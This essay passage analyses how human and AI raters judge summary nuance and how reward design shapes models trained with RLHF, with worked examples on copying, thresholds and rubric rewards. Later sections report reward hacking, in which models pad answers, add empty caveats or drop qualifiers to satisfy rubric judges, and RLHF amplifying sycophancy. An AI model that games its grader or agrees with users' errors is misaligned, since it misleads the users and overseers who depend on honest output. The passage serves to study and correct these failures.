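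### Rating one summary or comparing two

Most of these designs have raters judge one summary at a time, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether the format matters in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). They had 33 graduate students judge chatbot responses in 720 conversations. Each student rated individual responses from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between two responses to the same prompt and recorded how much better the chosen one was.

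Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was similar in both formats, at 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. The researchers found no evidence that comparisons give better data, although developers often assume they do.

But the two formats didn't produce the same labels. The researchers compared which response each student had rated higher with the student's direct choice. Counting "no preference" as a possible answer, the two matched only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases. Students also disagreed on different cases, with only about a quarter of the most disputed cases in one format among the most disputed in the other.

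This makes it harder to treat a divided vote as proof that a case is inherently subjective. Having raters judge one summary at a time might remove some disagreements about nuance and create others. The students had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", so the experiment varied the format but not the criteria.

More scores are not necessarily better. Song and colleagues had an AI rater give summaries either one overall score or separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They trained models on the resulting preferences, and people then evaluated the models' summaries on the same three qualities. The summaries averaged 0.82 out of 1 with either kind of feedback. The average rose to 0.88 only when the AI rater checked individual sentences and key facts. The researchers think the broad scores were too similar to one another, because nearly all summaries by recent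 models got a 4 or a 5. A developer who adds a 1-to-5 scale for tone may have the same problem.

### Few protocols ask about tone

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists 15 collections of human judgements that researchers use to test automatic measures of summary quality. In nine of them, people judged only whether the facts matched the source. None has a separate category for tone or certainty. Dai and colleagues think the usual categories are too narrow and neglect what a summary is for. They want people who write and use summaries to help draft the guidelines, since a summary of a medical appointment that is clear to a doctor may not be clear to the patient.

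Newer evaluations are more careful but still leave this gap. For *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026), 30 volunteers scored summaries on coverage, consistency, clarity, relevance and factual completeness, and had to justify each score briefly. None of these scales covered how sure a speaker sounded, which can matter a great deal in the forensic work the summaries were meant for. The researchers report a reliability of 0.91, using a statistic that rises with the number of raters. If all 30 scored the same summaries, 0.91 would be compatible with a correlation of only about 0.25 between any two raters.

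In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), raters compared pairs of summaries on six qualities. One item in ten was a hidden attention check with an obvious answer, such as a choice between an accurate summary and one with a clear hallucination. A rater could pass these, like most gold questions, by checking facts.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) has the closest thing to a question about tone. Eight experts in media and communication scored how well summaries preserved an article's moral framing, meaning the values through which it presents events. Each expert read three articles with five summaries apiece, scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and explained in writing why some scored higher than others. This let the experts compare summaries directly on a form of nuance. But each of the 24 articles was judged by only one expert, so the scores can't show whether experts agree about framing.

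### What happens to qualities that aren't on the list

A list of criteria may lead raters to neglect qualities it omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this if a rater has limited effort and the employer checks only the listed items. The policy can also come to neglect those qualities, and the evidence for this is more direct.

Wu and colleagues trained policies with one of their three reward models removed. Without the reward for relevance, answers became much less relevant. They grew from about 102 tokens to 179 and included large amounts of text copied from the passages, and their completeness score nearly tripled. Without the reward for factual accuracy, answers were more direct but contained far more invented information.

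Song and colleagues found smaller side effects when they trained models on one quality at a time. Training for conciseness alone raised conciseness from 0.45 to 0.89 and lowered completeness from 0.58 to 0.49. Training for faithfulness alone improved conciseness and left completeness almost unchanged. So a quality doesn't always decline when it is left out of training. The risk is greatest when a model can score better on the listed qualities by sacrificing the omitted one. For example, it could copy safe sentences and leave out the author's doubts.

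One remedy is to keep an overall question alongside the detailed ones. Stiennon and colleagues' overall scale explicitly let raters consider other qualities they thought important. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, raters scored each quality independently and then ranked six summaries from worst to best, with no ties. A rater who noticed that a summary had the wrong tone could rank it lower even if it scored well on everything else.

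But raters may answer the overall question by adding up the scores they have just given. In SEAHORSE, raters who thought a summary was unsupported or missed the main ideas also marked it as not concise over 99% of the time. Their instructions told them to, so this isn't evidence that raters do it by habit, but it shows how a broad question can end up repeating narrower ones. An overall score can also reflect preferences nobody meant to measure, such as the workers' preference for longer summaries in Liu and colleagues' study. Asking half the raters for their overall ranking first would show how much the detailed questions influence it.

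### A criteria sheet for one short source

Comparing a summary's tone with its source's is slow, but a criteria sheet can split the comparison into two quick readings. One rater answers a question about the summary's tone without seeing the source, another answers the same question about the source, and the summary passes if the answers match.

Take this invented report:

> Riverside Clinic offered evening appointments for three months. Missed appointments fell by a fifth. The manager was pleased but said the trial was too short to show whether the new hours were the reason. Nurses said the late shifts had exhausted them, and two have asked to leave.

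And three summaries of it:

> **Copied:** Riverside Clinic offered evening appointments for three months. Missed appointments fell by a fifth.
>
> **Flat:** Missed appointments fell by a fifth when Riverside Clinic offered evening hours. The manager was pleased but could not say whether the new hours were the reason. Nurses worked late shifts.
>
> **Faithful:** Missed appointments fell by a fifth when Riverside Clinic offered evening hours. The trial was too short to show whether the hours were the reason, and nurses say the late shifts have exhausted them.

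Raters answer the questions on tone and certainty from one text alone, and the rest with the report in front of them. The table gives the answers a careful rater would probably choose.

| Question | Report | Copied | Flat | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone: does the trial sound like a success, a failure or a mixture? | Mixture | Success | Success | Mixture |
| Certainty: did the new hours cause the fall? (yes / no / not known / text doesn't say) | Not known | Doesn't say | Not known | Not known |
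| Support: can you point to words in the report behind every statement? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main points: how many of these two are present, the fall in missed appointments and the nurses' exhaustion? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overall: rank the summaries for someone who won't see the report | – | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

All three summaries pass the support check, the one closest to the 2019 instructions. On the certainty question, the copy gets a different answer from the other two. The flat summary fails the tone question because it mentions the nurses without suggesting that anything went wrong for them.

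Two raters have a fair chance of giving the same answers, because each question has a few fixed options and concerns what one text conveys, not how good it is. First impressions should also matter less, since the person reading the summary isn't judging its quality. The overall ranking is more open to dispute, and someone who values brevity might put the copy second.

Splitting the work could also save a lot of reading time. At the speed de Langis and colleagues measured, a 500-word source takes nearly three minutes to read and a 40-word summary about 13 seconds. If 20 raters each compared one summary with the source, they would spend an hour reading in total. If two people read the source and others read only the summaries, the total would be ten minutes. Someone would still have to check each summary against the source to answer the support question.

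Nobody has tested this sheet, and it has some obvious weaknesses. Whoever writes the questions decides which parts of the message count, just as the writer of a fact list does. The certainty question tells a rater that the cause is in doubt, which might affect how they read the summary. Adding a few questions about matters the source doesn't raise would make the important ones stand out less. A developer should also have several people answer each question about the source first, and rewrite any they disagree on.

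The questions also have to suit the source. Asking about success or failure would not help with the Reddit post about voting machines, where the copied summary presented a made-up example as fact. A rater would need to answer whether the 20 extra votes were real or hypothetical, and only someone who had read the post would know to ask that.

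## How a reward should weigh accuracy against nuance

Raters using a criteria sheet judge each summary on several points, but the policy trains on a single number. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a faithful message relative to correct facts, or accept whatever weights the raters' choices imply. Training magnifies even small mistakes in those weights.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

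As an illustration, suppose the copied summary of the Mill Lane library report deserves 1.0 for accuracy and 0 for nuance. The rewritten summary deserves 1.0 for nuance but only 0.8 for accuracy, because it includes a conclusion that isn't in the report. If both qualities count equally, the rewritten summary wins by 1.8 to 1.0. But if raters give nuance a tenth of its due weight, the rewritten summary scores only 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and loses to the copy, which still scores 1.0.

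A lead of 0.1 hardly shows in the labels. It means that raters choose the copy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525$$

or 52.5% of the time. A developer would need about 1,600 comparisons of this kind to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors.

The effect on the policy is much larger, because the optimal policy is $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. If the starting model copies 20% of the time and otherwise writes the paraphrase, the odds of a copy are one to four. Training multiplies those odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$ when the copy's reward is 0.1 higher. The lower two rows of the table use the penalties from the 2019 experiment.

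| $\beta$ | Odds of a copy multiplied by | Copies after training | Copies if nuance had its due weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.03 | 28 | 88% | Almost none |

A strong penalty keeps the bias small, but it also limits how much a policy learns from a correct reward. When $\beta$ is 1 and the reward gives nuance the right weight, the model still copies a tenth of the time.

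The developer doesn't have to find the exact weight, because training magnifies a slight lean towards nuance as readily as a slight lean towards copying. In this example the two summaries tie when nuance has a fifth of its due weight. At three tenths, the paraphrase would lead by 0.1, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 copying would fall from 20% to 8%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The paper studies models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any trait an output either has or lacks. For copying, this means the optimal policy copies more than the starting model exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for copies than for other summaries.

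A few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose every paraphrase scores 0.9, while nine copies in ten score 0.75 and the tenth scores 1.25. Copies score 0.8 on average, yet with $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises copying from 20% to 47% because the policy learns to write the high-scoring copies. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect copying to fall.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the rest.

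The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. In 2019, the supervised model copied more news sentences than the zero-shot model, yet the policy that started from the supervised model copied far less than the one that started from the zero-shot model (30% against 98%). The starting rate and the raters' general preference can't explain that difference by themselves.

### Biases that the reward model adds

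Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, so the bias must already be in the reward. Even then, it may not come from the raters, because a reward model is an imperfect copy of their preferences.

OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries shows how far a reward model's scores can diverge from raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

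In another test, raters made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a second group of people preferred it (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. So the reward model was more biased towards length than people were. Better labels on nuance wouldn't necessarily remove this bias.

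The same reward model was very good at detecting one kind of factual error: it preferred the original reference summary to a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. A developer could test for nuance in the same way, by changing "may close" to "will close" and checking whether the score falls.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies (not summaries). After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

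Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. In 42 cases, they justified the swapped reply by citing its content. One person praised a reply they had not chosen as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

The swap experiment is good evidence that people pay little attention once they have chosen, and that asking raters for a reason afterwards is a weak check on their choice. It is weaker evidence that people who missed a swap had no real preference. In 69 cases, the person's reasons matched the reply they had originally chosen, so they may have been writing from memory without rereading the page. Another 71 explanations were too vague to link to either reply. In ordinary labelling, the system records the choice before anyone could swap it, so failing to notice a later swap doesn't make the label wrong.

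In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies after deliberately reversing some labels. The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the chosen output the higher score. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

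A short calculation shows why the two measures come apart. If raters choose one summary with probability $p$, and a random fraction $s$ of the labels are reversed, the recorded share becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 80% and $s$ at 30%, the recorded share is 62%. The better summary is still preferred most of the time, so a reward model that fits these labels ranks the pair correctly and pairwise accuracy doesn't change. But the difference between the two scores drops from 1.39 to 0.49.

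Randomly reversing labels shrinks the gaps for facts and for nuance by similar proportions. The gap for nuance shrinks more if the mistakes fall mainly on close calls, since we would expect many comparisons of emphasis to be close. When Wu reversed only the 30% of labels with the narrowest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the widest margins left most of it intact. This test is harsher than real rater error, since people who waver on close calls get some of them right.

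Noisy labels also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. If the labels on nuance are unreliable, a reward model may rely instead on something easy to measure, and the usual accuracy test will do little to reveal this.

### One score, two scores or a threshold

To compare ways of building the reward, it helps to add a third summary of the library report:

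> **Invented:** Mill Lane library now looks likely to stay open because a local donor will pay for its new roof.

We give this summary 1.0 for nuance because its outlook is right, but 0.3 for accuracy because the reason it gives is made up. The table shows rewards under three designs. The overall score comes from raters who give nuance a tenth of its due weight. The weighted score adds separate ratings for accuracy and nuance, with equal weight. Under the threshold rule, a summary with less than 0.7 for accuracy gets a reward of 0, and any other summary gets 1 plus its nuance score.

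| Summary | Accuracy | Nuance | One overall score | Weighted scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Invented | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 |

A single overall score lets raters reward qualities that nobody thought to list. But when raters undervalue nuance, as they do in summaries, the score undervalues it too, and the developer can't correct this because the score doesn't show how much weight raters gave to nuance.

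Scoring accuracy and nuance separately makes the weight on each visible and adjustable. With equal weights, the rewritten summary ranks first, but the invented one also ranks above the copy. This matters when the model can't write an accurate paraphrase, as the 2019 models usually couldn't, because it then either copies or invents. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of inventing rather than copying by 20.

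In this example, any weight between 0.2 and 0.7 for nuance puts the three summaries in the right order. The range narrows if the invention is harder to spot. If raters gave the summary containing the invention 0.7 for accuracy, the weight would have to be between 0.2 and 0.3. If they missed the invention completely, no weight would put the rewritten summary ahead of the one containing it.

The threshold ranks the summaries correctly without anyone having to decide how much nuance would offset a falsehood, but the result depends heavily on the pass mark. At 0.9, the rewritten summary would fail and receive no reward, and the policy would learn to copy even more strongly than under the biased overall score. This could easily happen with real criteria. On the seven-point accuracy scale that Stiennon and colleagues used, a pass mark of 6 would reject every summary that draws its own conclusion,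 while a misleading copy could still pass.

Accuracy above the pass mark also adds nothing to the reward. A summary with 0.7 for accuracy and 1.0 for nuance would score higher than one with 1.0 and 0.9, although most readers would probably prefer the second. And if all of a policy's attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

### Rubrics scored by an AI model

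Developers can also give an AI model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use its verdicts as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and another model judged whether each attempt met them. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

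$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In another version, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

The single-score version did best. The model trained with it scored 35.9% on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Giving that judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, which is about two thirds of the improvement, still without a rubric.

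Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer was concise. If the same is true of summaries, a question about what a particular source conveys will be more useful than "Does it keep the tone?" The criteria's weights mattered little, and removing the importance labels gave a slightly higher score (38.8%, against 37.2% with them).

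HealthBench also uses a rubric, however, so these results mostly show that training on one checklist helps a model do well on another.

### Meeting the criteria without the quality

Researchers at Scale AI, including some of the same people, later compared the two kinds of judgement directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a rubric and a fairly reliable AI judge. Three stronger AI models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

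On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics was partly responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they trained only one model in each condition.

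In about a sixth of the cases where a training judge wrongly gave credit, the answer made the main claim but lacked a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. For example, a judge that overlooks a missing qualifier would accept "the library will close" when the criterion is "the library may close".

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to adding criteria up. Its researchers trained a small model on medical criteria and measured its coverage (its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria) and its appropriateness (its score on separate criteria from doctors, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly). After training on a weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

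The researchers then kept the criteria unchanged and combined them differently.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria helped, but changing their weights didn't. Suppose a group has an easy criterion and a hard one, which the model meets independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and it is rewarded only when it meets both. The expected reward is $p_1 p_2$, so an increase in $p_1$ adds only $p_2$ times as much reward as it would under a plain sum. If the model meets the hard criterion one time in ten, getting better at the easy one adds only a tenth as much. The model can therefore no longer make up for missing the important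 point by meeting easy criteria.

This is similar to a threshold and has the same weakness. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group in their own version of the method, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the training sets of answers. Strict grouping may also be unnecessary, since giving partial credit for each group worked about as well.

Raising the KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning, much as in the top row of the copying table. Every reward in the table above left the model's appropriateness score well below where it started, though the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria.

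These results may not carry over to summaries. An AI model did all the scoring, and the trained models often did badly because they wrote too much, which a length limit would prevent. In the same study, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Grouping still suits summaries, because a qualification belongs with the fact it qualifies. If each of the library report's four main facts earns a quarter of the reward, the copied summary gets half. A grouped reward would pair the possible closure with the councillors' support, and the need for a roof with its lower cost, and give credit only for complete pairs. The copied summary would then get nothing, and the rewritten one would get full marks.

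A policy could still learn to include the right words without giving them appropriate weight. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes AI judges that gave high scores to empty assurances or defensive qualifications when the required content was missing. A criterion that rewards expressing uncertainty might therefore produce summaries that all end with "more research is needed". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with completeness criteria, which models satisfy by padding their answers.

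A developer can look for such weaknesses before training by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless change of wording could move it. For summaries, a developer could delete the good news, remove a "may" or add an empty caveat.

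A second judge can help catch grading errors during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger model from a different family to regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps and find criteria that the training judge had wrongly counted as met. The paper's remedy is to score a random subset of the criteria at each step. But a second judge using the same rubric can't detect qualities that the rubric leaves out, so some checks should compare whole summaries without the rubric.

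### Whether current models still lose nuance

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the largest test of one form of nuance. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers and abstracts, written by ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who it applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

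One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option". That description might be true, but it claims more than the abstract does.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first after a simple request and then after a request to avoid inaccuracies.

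| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by medical experts.

However, the measure counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, even if everything else stays the same. In every condition the researchers list for the four older models, the number of summaries that newly broadened a conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Much of the total may therefore reflect a stylistic habit that misleads readers less than leaving out the dose or the patients.

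Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measure certainty more directly in *Possible or Definite?*. They collected 1,200 medical documents and labelled the certainty of 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five phrases into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem.

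This is closer to the kind of loss that matters, since a doctor may order a scan for possible pneumonia but start treatment for definite pneumonia. A program extracted the phrases, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct, so the labels contain some errors. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which is among the strongest available in December 2026.

Counting cautious words can be a misleading way to measure how much of a source's doubt a summary keeps. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost many of the speakers' conversational expressions of doubt and gained a smaller number of formal ones. The summaries sounded careful but expressed less doubt than the speakers had.

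The evidence that raters cause these losses is indirect. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who judge model outputs may favour confident, widely applicable answers, and that models learn to provide them. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, as they would expect if it had been through less of this training. But they had no access to any of the models' preference labels, and we can't tell how a company trained a model from the fact that it was released as a preview.

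Causes other than raters' preferences could produce the same overstated summaries. Scientists and journalists often overstate findings, so a model could learn the habit from its original training text, as Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest. A request for a short summary encourages a model to cut qualifications, whatever raters think of them. A general human dislike of hedging also wouldn't explain the large differences between companies' models.

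To test whether raters cause summaries to lose qualifications, researchers would first have to measure the loss in the same model before and after training on preferences. If the model already dropped as many qualifications before training, the raters couldn't be the main cause. Researchers would also need to show raters pairs of summaries that differ only in a qualification and see which they prefer. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one on ordinary labels and one on labels from people who had checked every qualification against the source. If only the second copy kept the qualifications, the labels would be responsible.
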